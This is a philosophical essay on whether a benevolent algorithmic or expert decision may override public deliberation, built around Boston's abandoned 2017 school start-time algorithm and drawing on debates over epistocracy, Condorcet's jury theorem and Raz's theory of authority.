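# Can a Benevolent Automated Decision Legitimately Override Public Deliberation?

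## The question and a test case: Boston's school timetable

Public authorities make many decisions that apply to people whether or not they agree, such as when the school day begins, which child gets a place, and who receives a benefit. These are *binding decisions*, unlike advice, which people may ignore. A binding decision has *legitimacy* when it is morally permissible to impose it by coercion. Political philosophers have long disagreed about where legitimacy comes from, with some looking to the good a decision does and others to how people reached it. This disagreement now matters in practice because software can search through far more options than any committee. Suppose an algorithm, an expert body or an AI system finds a decision that would leave people better off, but the people affected are still arguing about it or have rejected it. Imposing it anyway would *override* them, meaning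 that it would put a binding decision in place of one that a public process has reached or is still entitled to reach. The question is whether a better result could ever give anyone the right to do that.

Boston came close to such a case in 2017. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote software that calculated new start times for the city's public schools. The Boston School Committee, which governs those schools, approved the reform unanimously. Parents protested, and the superintendent dropped the plan sixteen days after the vote. Many opponents shared the planners' main aim of later start times for teenagers, so the dispute was about what else the city could ask of families to achieve it.

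### What the algorithm worked out

Boston staggers its school hours so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that a 1990 policy divided the schools into three tiers, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which were supposed to swap start times every five years. The district never enforced the swap, and most schools kept their 1990 start times while transport spending grew to more than a tenth of a $1 billion budget.

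In the winter of 2016 the district launched a public competition for a better way to plan its buses, and the three MIT researchers won it. Their method assigns pupils to stops within walking distance, then links each school's stops into bus trips. It draws up several alternative sets of trips for every school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It picks one set per school only once every school has its alternatives, because the best routes for one school may make it hard for buses to go on to the next. The resulting plan needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had drawn by hand. The district cautiously took 50 buses off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million and left the average ride at about 23 minutes. The later quarrel did not undo this part of the work.

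Start times are a harder problem, since moving one school changes which buses are free for the others. For each pair of schools S and S′ and possible start times t and t′, Bertsimas and his students computed a cost c(S, t, S′, t′). The cost is low when a bus can finish a trip for one school and begin a trip for the other with little idling or empty driving. The transport cost of a whole timetable is roughly the sum of these costs over all pairs. No computer can check every timetable, so the software starts from one, picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while the rest stay fixed, and repeats until such changes stop helping. The calculation also includes the district's other aims, and somebody has to decide how much each should count.

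The resulting timetable would have raised the share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 who start at 8 a.m. or later from 27% to more than 94%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. It would have cut the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later summary of the project, reports a saving of $12 million a year beyond the money already saved on routes. It also reports that 85% of schools would have had new hours, with a median change of one hour. The office of Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, counted 17 elementary schools whose schedules would shift by two hours or more, according to the Boston.com explainer *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*.

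Parents and staff liked start times between 8:00 and 8:30 best, but if every school had started then, buses could no longer have served one school after another, and the cost would have risen sharply. Bertsimas and colleagues plotted satisfaction against the number of buses and found that even a slight gain in satisfaction required many more buses.

### Consultation, vote and withdrawal

The district had already proposed new school hours in late 2016, for the following September. The Boston Teachers Union asked it to hold off unless the changes were thoughtful, transparent and complete before school registration opened. The district postponed the changes, saying it needed time for analysis and consultation.

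A year later, the district claimed in its slides for the School Committee, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), that it had engaged about 20,000 people. About half of that figure consists of website views. The rest is stronger evidence of engagement: 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered a survey, 1,660 people used an online form, and officials met a few hundred residents and students in person. The responses were discouragingly divided. At one large elementary school, where the survey drew 76 responses, every possible start time from 7:00 to 9:30 had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. The slides quote a parent who concluded that planners should take parental preference "largely off the table" and design around children's biology and efficiency. This is already a small argument for overriding people, on the grounds that they will never agree and planners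 should therefore decide.

The School Committee took up school start times on 6 December 2017. The official notice, the City of Boston's *School Committee meeting* (2017), invited public testimony, and the agenda listed start times as an item for action. The Committee unanimously passed a policy with a set of priorities, which Superintendent Tommy Chang listed in a letter to families that a state senator published (Brownsberger (2017), in *Boston School Hours*). Secondary schools should start after 8:00 and elementary schools should finish before 4:00. Pupils with special needs or medical issues should come first, savings should go back to classrooms, and there should be programmes before and after school. NBC Boston reported after the vote that the district would announce the hours for individual schools the following afternoon. So most families could speak about the aims before the vote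 but saw their own child's hours only afterwards.

A week later parents packed the Committee's meeting. One parent, Amanda Warren, told CBS News in *Boston Parents Voice Concerns Over New School Start Times* that she would have to leave work to fetch her daughter at 1:15 p.m. and that she was not paid for hours she missed. Another, Rosie Hanlon, thought people should give the plan a chance. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that about 80 people spoke against the plan and that signs read "Families over algorithms". She adds that some schools were to start at 7:15 a.m. instead of 9:30, and that families with children of different ages faced as many as three bus schedules. Nearly 9,000 people signed an online petition.

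The elected City Council had no vote on school hours, but it could still put pressure on the district. Five councillors asked the district to reconsider. Four introduced an order for a hearing, and a fifth, Tito Jackson, introduced a resolution of disapproval. The Council did not vote on the resolution that day because its rules require unanimous consent to act on a matter the day it is introduced, according to meeting notes published by Fort Point Boston (2017). Wu announced that she would vote against the school budget if the timetable stood.

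Chang first responded on 15 December by saying that the policy was sound and the district would keep to it, but he postponed setting the final hours until mid-January and called ten more meetings. On 22 December he dropped the plan. He said it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than officials intended, the Associated Press reported. He added that the existing hours still contained "institutional inequities" and that the district would seek wider input before trying again.

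### Who would have gained

Both camps appealed to equity, and the old timetable did favour some families. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and the average start time of its elementary schools, with later starts in wealthier areas. They also found that economically disadvantaged high-school students started disproportionately early. Goodman reports the district's own analysis by race, which found that under the old hours a start between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common only among white pupils, 39% of whom had one. Under the new hours, about 54% of pupils in every major group would have had one.

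Opponents disputed this in two ways. QUEST (2017), a parents' group, read the district's equity statement as showing that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose start times between 8 and 9. That contradicts Goodman's figures unless the two accounts count different schools or age groups. The Boston branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP and two allied groups made a different objection, which I think is more damaging.

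In their joint statement, which QUEST quotes, they called the decision "not racially equitable", and in a letter the NAACP and other civil rights groups focused on the burden of adjusting to the new hours. Parents of colour more often hold low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so they would find it harder to rearrange work around a school day that ends at 1:15, or to pay for care afterwards. One parent, Johannah Haney, said care for two children at a local YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. The district had measured the distribution of hours, but a fair distribution can still be hardest on the families least able to adjust.

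The protesters' standing also came into question. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city's political process. Ito (2018) recounts in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that he reconsidered after meeting the MIT team. The researchers showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, in a school system where white families make up about 15%. Ito came to think that privileged families had defended good hours at the expense of poorer ones. A photograph is thin evidence for that, and the meeting favoured people with free evenings, since one father wrote on Brownsberger's site that he spoke at around ten at night. But fewer parents also answered the survey at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, so poorer families were probably under-represented in both the consultation and the revolt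 against its result.

### Being right and having the right

*Authority* is the right to decide for others and to be obeyed, which is different from being correct. The MIT team probably knew better than anyone in Boston how to arrange the buses, but it had no right to set any school's hours. The School Committee had that right in law, and would have had it even if the timetable had been poor. The legal right does not by itself settle whether it was morally permissible to impose the new hours, which is the question of legitimacy.

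Legitimacy also differs from *perceived legitimacy*, which is people's belief that a decision or decider is legitimate. Researchers can measure this belief with surveys and experiments. Goodman observes that "the machine says so" can be a powerful source of legitimacy, meaning perceived legitimacy in the terms used here. In Boston, the machine seems to have had the opposite effect on many parents. Their anger is good evidence that they did not accept the decision, but neither their anger nor a unanimous vote establishes whether the Committee acted rightly.

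The parents engaged in *contestation*, which means challenging a decision through protest, appeal, courts or elections, with a real chance of changing it. Boston gave parents ample opportunity to do this as a group, but very little as individual households. Goodman points out that the district had not built a procedure through which a single family could ask for a different result and see how granting it would affect everyone else.

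A benevolent aim also doesn't guarantee a beneficial result. The planners wanted healthier teenagers, young children home before dark, lower costs and a fairer spread of hours. Nobody knows how far the timetable would have achieved these aims, because no school ever used it. The 94% figure describes the timetable, not its effects on sleep or grades. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start school no earlier than 8:30, so a start just after 8:00 would have met the district's target but still been earlier than doctors recommend. Even if the timetable had brought large benefits overall, it would have left Warren with less pay.

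Explanation can resolve only part of this dispute, because people disagreed about values as well as facts. Evidence could change a reasonable parent's mind about whether a 7:15 start harms a seven-year-old, but two parents with the same information may still disagree about how much disruption to a young family is worth an extra hour's sleep for a teenager. Goodman's companion essay in The Regulatory Review likewise distinguishes two reasons people may resist an algorithm: they do not understand it, or they prefer other trade-offs.

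Ito believes that parents would have agreed the new timetable was better on the whole if they had understood what the software was optimising. Bertsimas made a similar point to K-12 Dive, saying that when your own children lose out "it is hard to see the big picture". Both may be right about some parents. But neither offers evidence that the objectors would have changed their minds, and a parent can see the big picture and still reject the weights used to produce the timetable. Goodman allows for such disagreement. She writes that the team could have re-run the model to favour stability and might have won more support, though more stability would have meant less equity. No calculation can determine which of the two a city should prefer.

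### Three accounts of legitimacy

*Instrumentalism* is the view that a decision procedure is legitimate because of the results it produces. An instrumentalist treats votes, consultations and expert planning as tools and favors whichever works best. She could defend the timetable by its expected benefits and, if more knowledgeable people reliably choose better, might also defend epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. But she need not side with the planners, because she judges a procedure by its results over many decisions, and officials may plan more carefully when they know that protest can stop them. Imposing a decision also has consequences. One mother told the Committee, in testimony that QUEST reproduces, that parents were already talking of leaving.

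*Proceduralism* holds that a decision's legitimacy depends on how people made it, but it is hard to say which features of the procedure count. Boston's procedure included public notice, testimony and a unanimous vote. However, families could not inspect a timetable before the vote, and officials heard less from poorer parents than from others. A proceduralist who cares about lawful votes will find the decision legitimate, while one who cares about an informed and equal say may not. The usual objection to proceduralism is that it requires accepting a bad timetable if a good procedure produced it.

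On mixed views, legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. One version sets a minimum standard for results and leaves everything above it to a fair procedure, so no vote could legitimize school hours that endangered children. Another treats good results and equal participation as separate reasons that add up, so a large enough benefit might make up for a modest flaw in the process. The two versions can lead to different conclusions about Boston if the consultation fell below an acceptable minimum. If the first version also set a minimum for procedure, it might rule out the timetable however much good it did, while under the second the answer would depend on how much good it did. A mixed view therefore has to specify what happens when procedure and results support different conclusions, and much of the later argument is about that.

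### How much the software decided

Automation comes in degrees. At the lowest, a system advises and people decide. In the middle, the system's output takes effect unless a person vetoes it. At the highest, the system decides alone. The middle degree can become close to the highest when the person with the veto lacks the time or knowledge to use it.

Boston's start times involved the lowest degree of automation. Officials set the aims, the software produced timetables, the Committee voted and the superintendent withdrew the plan. As The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) put it, "It was people who made the final call". Bus routing is slightly more automated. According to Route Fifty (2019), the district runs the algorithm each summer to create a master schedule, which staff then change by hand through the year. Software that ranks patients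 for a donor organ comes closer to deciding, though people write its rules.

Advice can still carry a lot of power. Parents could not run the model, so they could not show that a gentler timetable was affordable, and a single finished plan encourages people simply to accept or reject it. Delarue and Martin drew this lesson when San Francisco asked for help in December 2020. They worked with Lian on a problem she describes in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*: policymakers understand the aims but cannot do the optimisation, and the researchers who can do it lack insight into the aims. The team gave officials a spreadsheet that let them tick constraints and see good timetables within tens of seconds, whereas the Boston model had needed 30 minutes. By April 2021 the district had new hours and expected to save nearly $5.5 million a year. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue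 now teaches, reports that a later survey of elementary parents and staff suggested majority approval.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A California law required later starts, so San Francisco had little choice but to change. Its pupils were also learning at home when the district chose the new hours, so many families had no settled school run to disrupt. Officials were the ones using the spreadsheet, so San Francisco gave more control over the algorithm to policymakers, not to parents.

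### Which process was the public one?

Whether the Boston timetable counts as an override depends on which public process it would have displaced. The obvious candidate is the School Committee, which held the legal power, heard testimony and voted without dissent. But the mayor, not the voters, appoints its members, choosing from a panel's nominees. The panel's minutes from the week before the vote list mayoral appointees alongside representatives of parents' groups and the teachers' union (Boston School Committee Nominating Panel, 2017). The public therefore had an indirect role in choosing the Committee.

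If the Committee's vote was the public process, the new timetable did not override that process but carried out its decision, which the superintendent then set aside under pressure from a crowd that nobody had appointed or elected. If the process was still open on 6 December because families had yet to see what the policy meant for them, enforcing the timetable the next September would have overridden it, and the protest prevented that.

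One could also treat the vote and the protest as two stages of a single process, in which an appointed body proposes and the people affected can object. This fits what happened better than either of the other readings. But the process needs a rule for when objections end, or any group with enough time can keep a decision open indefinitely. In Boston, delay kept the existing timetable in place. Children continued to attend school at hours that were just as binding as the proposed ones, under a 1990 policy whose promised rotation had never taken place.

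## The argument from better outcomes

The case for override starts from the fact that keeping an old arrangement, as Boston did, also has consequences. If somebody can tell which option would leave people better off, it seems perverse to keep a worse one because a vote or a protest favoured it.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this thought in an older form, as an argument for rule by the wise, and one of its clearest statements comes from an opponent. David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), listed the claims that anyone must accept in order to conclude that those who know best should rule. He wanted to find the weakest of them. Adapted to a single public decision, which an official, a panel or a piece of software might make, the argument has three premises:

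1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Some person, group or system identifies the better outcomes more reliably than the public does.
3. Whoever identifies them more reliably should decide.

It follows that this person, group or system should decide, even if the public has chosen differently or is still entitled to choose. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), notes that many democrats have denied the first premise by treating political answers as personal preferences, while others have denied the second by claiming that everyone is about equally knowledgeable. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead rejects the third premise, arguing that being an expert does not make anyone the boss. The dispute over the third premise matters only if the first two are true.

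Estlund had in mind a fairly stable elite with power over every decision. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extends the argument to algocracy, his term for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. Following Lippert-Rasmussen, he points out that a decider may have better knowledge for only a narrow set of decisions or a short time. This makes the second premise much easier to accept. For example, software could arrange buses better than a school committee even if it couldn't handle decisions about teaching or taxes.

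### What its defenders claim

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians drawn from the book's first chapter, he nonetheless agrees with Estlund that expertise gives nobody a right to rule. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she may not force him to follow a diet. Brennan instead argues that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies reducing their power to protect innocent people from their mistakes. He calls this the anti-authority tenet.

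The argument is stronger for votes than for diets, because a voter who ignores the evidence helps to impose a bad law on everyone, while a man who ignores his dietitian mostly harms himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites a good deal of data showing that citizens of large democracies know little about politics, and studies in which people reason towards conclusions that suit their political identity. Estlund asks who made the expert the boss, and Brennan therefore asks the same about the majority.

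He concludes that we ought to adopt epistocracy if some form of it, with all its realistic flaws, would perform better than democracy. He also concludes that there are good grounds to presume some feasible form would, and that either system is just if the two would perform equally well. He concedes that nobody has enough evidence to definitely favour epistocracy, because nobody has tried its most promising forms.

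Brennan lists five forms of epistocracy. A state could restrict the vote to citizens who show competence, or give competent citizens extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed. It could choose citizens by lottery and let them vote once they had completed some training. It could weight everyone's vote by a quiz on basic political knowledge, perhaps correcting for income, race and sex. These four forms change who votes or how much each vote counts before the public reaches a decision. Only the fifth overrides a decision the public has already made, by letting a body of experts veto what a democratic assembly has passed. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, prefers to keep the suffrage as wide as possible and weight votes by competence, which would leave no separate body with the power to override. So a person can accept most of what epistocrats propose and still reject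 any power to override a public decision once it is made.

The anti-authority tenet is also too weak to establish the third premise. It is a reason to take power away from incompetent people, but Brennan says it leaves open what, if anything, justifies political power. Showing that a crowd decided badly therefore does not show that software may decide instead.

Richard Arneson (2004) gives a more direct justification in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*. He takes a maxim from a Bertolt Brecht play, that things belong to people who are good for them, and applies it to political power. He thinks a person has a moral right to exercise power only to the extent that granting it produces the best consequences overall. In his view, being born into a modern society no more entitles someone to an equal say than being born a noble entitles someone to power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia,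 his reasoning is that political power is power over other people, and only protecting their interests or rights could justify holding it.

Arneson is an instrumentalist, but he has no contempt for voters. He calls himself a democrat because he expects democracy to bring the best results in a wide range of modern conditions. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he adds that a system should always be compared with the feasible alternatives, so one with miserable results is still the right one if every other would do a little worse. An instrumentalist might also care more about whether people live as social equals than about their welfare, and still find that elections fail to make them equals. Arneson imagines a society, based on Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, that is rigidly hierarchical despite its democratic procedures. Its permanent Protestant majority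 uses free elections to subordinate Catholics, who keep their votes and their right to speak.

Arneson's best case for obedience to the competent is a beach rescue. A boat full of refugees sinks offshore, and the sunbathers all have a duty to help if they can do so without excessive burden. Only the few with lifeguard training can organise the others into a team that saves everyone. Arneson concludes that each sunbather must obey the lifeguards, since comforting other sunbathers or swimming out among sharks would not fulfil the duty to rescue. This seems right, but the sunbathers have three advantages that the families arguing over school hours lacked: they already share an aim, the aim is urgent, and in the version Arneson describes, the rescue places no excessive burden on anyone.

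Arneson himself rejects the third premise as it stands. Experts might make better laws and still leave people worse off, because people may be more public-spirited and willing to cooperate when they have an equal vote. He therefore thinks competence matters only to the extent that giving power to the competent would improve results overall.

Estlund qualifies this defence of voting by arguing that taking part in politics improves people's character only if they can hope that the system serves their aims well. The educational value of a democracy could not justify it if it reliably produced bad decisions, and livelier citizens would be poor compensation for atrocities that experts could have prevented.

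Steven Wall (2007) reaches instrumentalism, the view that democracy is justified only by its results, by rejecting an important rival. *Democracy and equality* argues that the ideal of political equality, on its most plausible interpretations, has no independent power to justify anything. If so, instrumentalism gains indirect support. Li (2022) replies that people have an interest in being equal authors of their political community, and that this interest is part of equal citizenship. Citizens would then lose something if a benevolent decider took over, even if they liked the decision.

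A further argument challenges people who dislike epistocracy but accept constitutional courts. Courts with the power to strike down laws violate political equality, but they are often defended on the grounds that they produce better outcomes. Borgebund and Matravers (2024), in *Judicial review, plural weighted voting, and democracy*, examine the claim that giving extra votes to the competent can be defended in the same way. They treat this claim as a reductio: anyone who finds plural voting unacceptable must reject judicial review too. The argument can also run the other way. Someone confident that courts may overrule legislatures would have to explain why better results justify that inequality and not others.

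### Whether some outcomes are simply better

The quickest way to block the argument is to deny that political decisions can be right or wrong. Estlund shows that some theorists have been drawn to this denial partly because it is politically convenient. The economist Kenneth Arrow, for example, rejected the idea of an objective social good partly because people could use it to justify "government by the elite". The worry is understandable, but the risk that people will abuse a claim is not evidence that the claim is false.

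Estlund also thinks that democrats should not rest their case on such a deep and permanently controversial view. They would give up a lot by doing so. For example, a parent who calls a timetable unfair even though a committee approved it unanimously is using a standard that the vote did not create. Estlund argues that once people hold policies to any standard, even one that is not timeless or universal, policies can fall short of it, and that is enough for talk of political truth to make sense.

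So the first premise is hard to reject outright. The trouble begins when a planner needs it to rank two actual policies.

Suppose a plan gives 40 people 20 units of welfare each and takes 5 units from each of 60 others. The gains total 800 and the losses 300, so the plan raises total welfare by 500. If everyone votes in their own interest, the plan loses 60 to 40, because the vote doesn't reflect that each winner gains four times as much as each loser loses. But the total doesn't show how many people lose or who they are.

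One might reply that losses should count for more than gains. If each unit of loss has weight *w*, the total is 800 − 300*w*. The total is +500 at a weight of 1 and becomes negative once the weight exceeds about 2.7. A planner who gives losses a weight of 2.5 would therefore impose the plan, and a colleague who gives them a weight of 3 would abandon it, even though they agree about every effect it will have on every person.

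Further measurement of the same 100 people cannot show which planner is right about the extra weight given to losses. Better data can correct the 20 and the 5, or reveal that 70 people lose instead of 60, and psychologists can measure how much a typical person dislikes a loss compared with an equal gain. But the units in the example already measure welfare, so they include however much the loss hurts. The extra weight is a moral judgment, made perhaps because people have built their lives around what they already have, or because these particular losers are poor.

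If the public chooses the weight, somebody still has to decide how to combine people's answers. Suppose a perfectly accurate survey finds that 60% of people choose a weight of 3 and 40% choose a weight of 1. The average is 2.2, which gives the plan a score of +140, but the median is 3, which gives it a score of −100.

Compensation would help in some cases. If each winner could hand over 7.5 units, the losers would break even and the winners would keep 12.5 each, so the weight on losses would no longer matter. Cities can pay for childcare, but they can't easily return an afternoon with a young child or a job with fixed hours. And if a plan could compensate its losers but doesn't, they are still worse off.

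In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls explained why people who reason well continue to disagree in this way. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People may agree on which considerations are relevant and still differ about their weight. Many concepts are vague, and people's experience over their lives shapes how they apply them. The two planners in the example above differ only about weight, so neither has to be selfish or confused. As Estlund summarises Rawls, such disagreements are unlikely to disappear from a modern democracy without oppression.

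Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people need a common decision even while they disagree about what justice requires. Even if there is a right answer, it does not end the disagreement, since each side believes it already has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia places him among those who hold that an equal say respects each person's point of view on matters of common concern. Valentini argues that the value of democracy depends on how deep such disagreement goes. She believes that reasonable disagreement about justice is usually deep in real politics, and that justice itself demands democracy when it is. If the disagreement were thin, she would value democracy only for its results, if at all.

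Some public decisions can still be criticized, because some outcomes are bad on any weighting a reasonable person could propose. Famine and mass death are the clearest examples. If the plan in the example instead saved 40 people from starvation, and each of them gained 1,000 units rather than 20, it would fail only if losses counted more than 133 times as much as gains. People who disagree about whether the right weight is 1 or 3 would agree on this case. Estlund later used a similar list of evils, including war, famine, epidemic and genocide, in *Democratic Authority* (2008) to explain what political decisions should avoid.

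Even less dramatic choices may have a ranking that holds without agreement on the exact weights. If everyone's proposed weight in the original example fell between 1 and 2.5, the plan would beat the status quo at every proposed weight. A planner can test how far a recommendation depends on contested weights. If the ranking stays the same across all the weights that people reasonably defend, the planner can appeal to the first premise without taking sides. Otherwise, "the better outcome" means the better outcome according to the planner's weights.

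### Whether anyone identifies them more reliably

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word *guardianship*, after Plato's guardians, for rule by people of superior knowledge and virtue. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that such rulers would have to understand the proper ends of government, know the means to those ends, and be reliably disposed to pursue them. A specialist's training covers at most some of the means. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises Dahl as concluding that these demands are practically impossible to satisfy and that no identifiable group has shown the required competence.

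Rost asks whether this criticism applies to guardianship itself or only to human guardians, whose limitations a machine might lack. A superintelligent system might appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have. The answer probably differs for each of Dahl's requirements. Computers have already outperformed people at finding efficient means, as the Boston bus routes show. But more computing power does nothing to ensure that a system pursues the right ends, and people with their own interests choose what it optimises.

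People can also easily mistake knowing more than others for knowing enough. Arneson finds this mistake in an argument that the philosopher David Copp stated, without endorsing it, for rule by a small intelligentsia. One group may know far more than everyone else and still lack facts that only the others have. A planner may know the sleep research thoroughly but not know who collects a child at 1:15 in the afternoon. Arneson adds that the truths relevant to a decision change from issue to issue, sometimes abruptly, so the best judge of one question may be a poor judge of the next.

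Any test for selecting better judges may also distort the result. According to the demographic objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a criterion of expertise is likely to select people from similar backgrounds, whose shared biases then harm the decisions they make for everyone else. Brennan's statistical corrections to the quiz are meant to reduce this problem, though they can adjust only for recorded characteristics.

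#### Many voters against one expert

Defenders of democracy also reply that a large group of mediocre judges can outperform an excellent one. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Voters decide sincerely and independently, and each has the same probability *p*, above one half, of picking the correct answer. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter.

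For an odd number of voters *n*, one adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. A majority vote among about forty such voters is as accurate as a single expert who is right 90% of the time. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, the formula gives about 97.7% for 10,000 voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 99.97% for this case, which is too high.

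The majority's accuracy drops sharply if the assumptions fail. If voters are right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so a large electorate with a shared misconception is less accurate than a small one. Independence is just as important. If all 101 voters copy one commentator who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If they copy the commentator on half of all questions and think for themselves on the rest, the majority's accuracy averages about 79%. Real voters share news sources, parties and prejudices. Critics add that relevant information often stays within one class, region or occupation, so large groups of voters miss it together.

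Automation can weaken independence further. People who consult the same AI system before voting may all repeat its errors, and a panel of copies of one model may also share the same errors. If a city's residents all relied on one system, each resident's judgement could therefore improve while the majority's judgement got worse.

The theorem is also an odd one for a democrat to rely on. It assumes that one answer is correct, so anyone who uses it against the second premise has already accepted the first. It also assumes that people vote for what they think is right, but the 60 losers in the earlier example were voting to protect themselves. And if its assumptions held in a large electorate, members of the minority would have strong reason to conclude that they were mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this result objectionably authoritarian, because citizens would owe the majority their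 agreement as well as their obedience.

In work published in 2013, Hélène Landemore drew on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about group problem-solving, rather than on errors cancelling out. Each problem-solver in their model has a few methods for improving a solution and stops when none of them works, and another then continues from that point. The group gets stuck only where no member can find an improvement. The best individual performers tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places, while a random group of weaker performers has more ways to improve the solution. Under the theorem's conditions, the random group typically does better than the group of the best performers.

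Landemore concluded that we can expect democracy to make better decisions than rule by experts. Other scholars dispute both the theorem and her use of it. The model assumes that all problem-solvers agree about what counts as an improvement, but citizens may disagree about how much a loss matters. Diversity can help them find a timetable nobody had thought of, but the model offers no way to choose between a gentler timetable and a fairer one.

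Rost also notes that Landemore's argument concerns people whose minds work in broadly the same way, and that nobody has shown whether it applies when one participant thinks unlike any human group. If a machine finds improvements that people miss, and people find improvements that the machine misses, the reasoning behind the theorem supports combining them, but not replacing the group with the machine.

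Two older arguments for democracy concern information and motive. John Dewey argued that even experts who know how best to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems are. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. He reasoned that politicians who face elections and newspapers have good reason to respond to hunger. Voting can also give politicians reason to provide everyday benefits. After African Americans regained the vote in the United States in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state.

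These observations make it hard to compare experts and the public as if they were independent, since officials may be reliable partly because the public can punish them. A single override by a government that still faces elections would leave most of this pressure in place, but a permanent transfer of power would remove it. A record of good decisions made under public scrutiny would be weak evidence of how the same officials or software would perform without that scrutiny.

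### What accurate prediction leaves open

Forecasting allows a fair comparison between AI systems and people, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues presented in 2025, tests forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. On a sample of 200 questions, expert human forecasters were more accurate than the best language model tested. Developers have since released far stronger models, so this result is a poor guide to what current systems can do. A defense of public deliberation should not rely on people remaining better forecasters than AI systems.

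Judicial decisions are harder to score. Also in 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers tried but failed to prompt the model to decide more like them.

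The experiment clearly measured the difference between the model and the judges, but it could not show which pattern of decisions was the mistake, because that depends on what judging is for. One could call the model the better judge because it applied the law and ignored irrelevant feelings, or call the judges better because they noticed something about the defendant that a decent legal system should take into account.

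Estlund contrasts judging political wisdom with judging a car mechanic's skill. If one mechanic gets your car running smoothly and another fails, you have good evidence of who is more skilled, because you already know that a car should run smoothly. Politics has no such agreed measure. Some politicians are better than others at lowering taxes or building friendly relations with a rival, but political wisdom includes knowing when to do these things, and citizens disagree about that. A politician's success at reaching goals is therefore not enough to show that they choose goals well.

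Any attempt to certify a wise decider in advance faces the same difficulty. Arneson thinks we can test for neutral skills such as strategic reasoning and knowledge of public affairs, but he points out that people can use those skills for bad ends as easily as for good ones. The argument requires a neutral test for recognising justice. Although Arneson thinks that only results justify political power, he admits that "we do not have a clue how to construct such a test".

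A machine could partly fill the gap by predicting what weights people would choose after long reflection. A planner with that information would probably make fewer foolish proposals. But it would still be a prediction about people's opinions, and people sometimes endorse terrible policies even after long reflection. In the example with 100 people, a perfect forecaster would know that 40 of them will gain 20 units and 60 will lose 5, but nobody could tell from what happened afterwards whether the correct weight on losses was 2 or 3.

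This limitation matters much less when there is no serious dispute about the aim. If an AI system reliably predicted which of two relief plans would prevent a famine, and a public assembly was about to choose the other, the relevant skill would be prediction. Some outcomes would be better on every reasonable weighting, and the system would identify them more reliably than the assembly. The system's right to decide would then depend entirely on the third premise.

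## Knowing best and having the right to decide

Even if an automated system chooses better than the public on some matter, anyone who wants it to decide must still explain how its verdict could give other people a duty to obey. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the explanation most favourable to experts. Under his *service conception* of authority, an authority earns its right to give orders by helping the people who receive them.

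### Authority as a service

Raz worked out the idea in the 1970s and 1980s and defended a revised version in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He sets two conditions for legitimate authority. According to the *normal justification thesis*, a person must be likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority's orders than if she doesn't. The *independence condition* requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

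One of Raz's examples is the law on dangerous medicines. The experts behind it know more about drugs than most patients, so a patient who follows it is less likely to harm herself or others. She also has little reason to want to settle questions of drug safety personally. But Raz thinks she may well have to decide for herself whether to take a permitted drug. If the law served the manufacturers instead of the patients, it might have no authority over her.

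According to Raz's *pre-emption thesis*, an authority's order replaces some of the reasons people already had, while an adviser gives them one more reason to weigh. In *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, Himma quotes Raz as saying that the order is a reason "not to be added to all other relevant reasons when assessing what to do".

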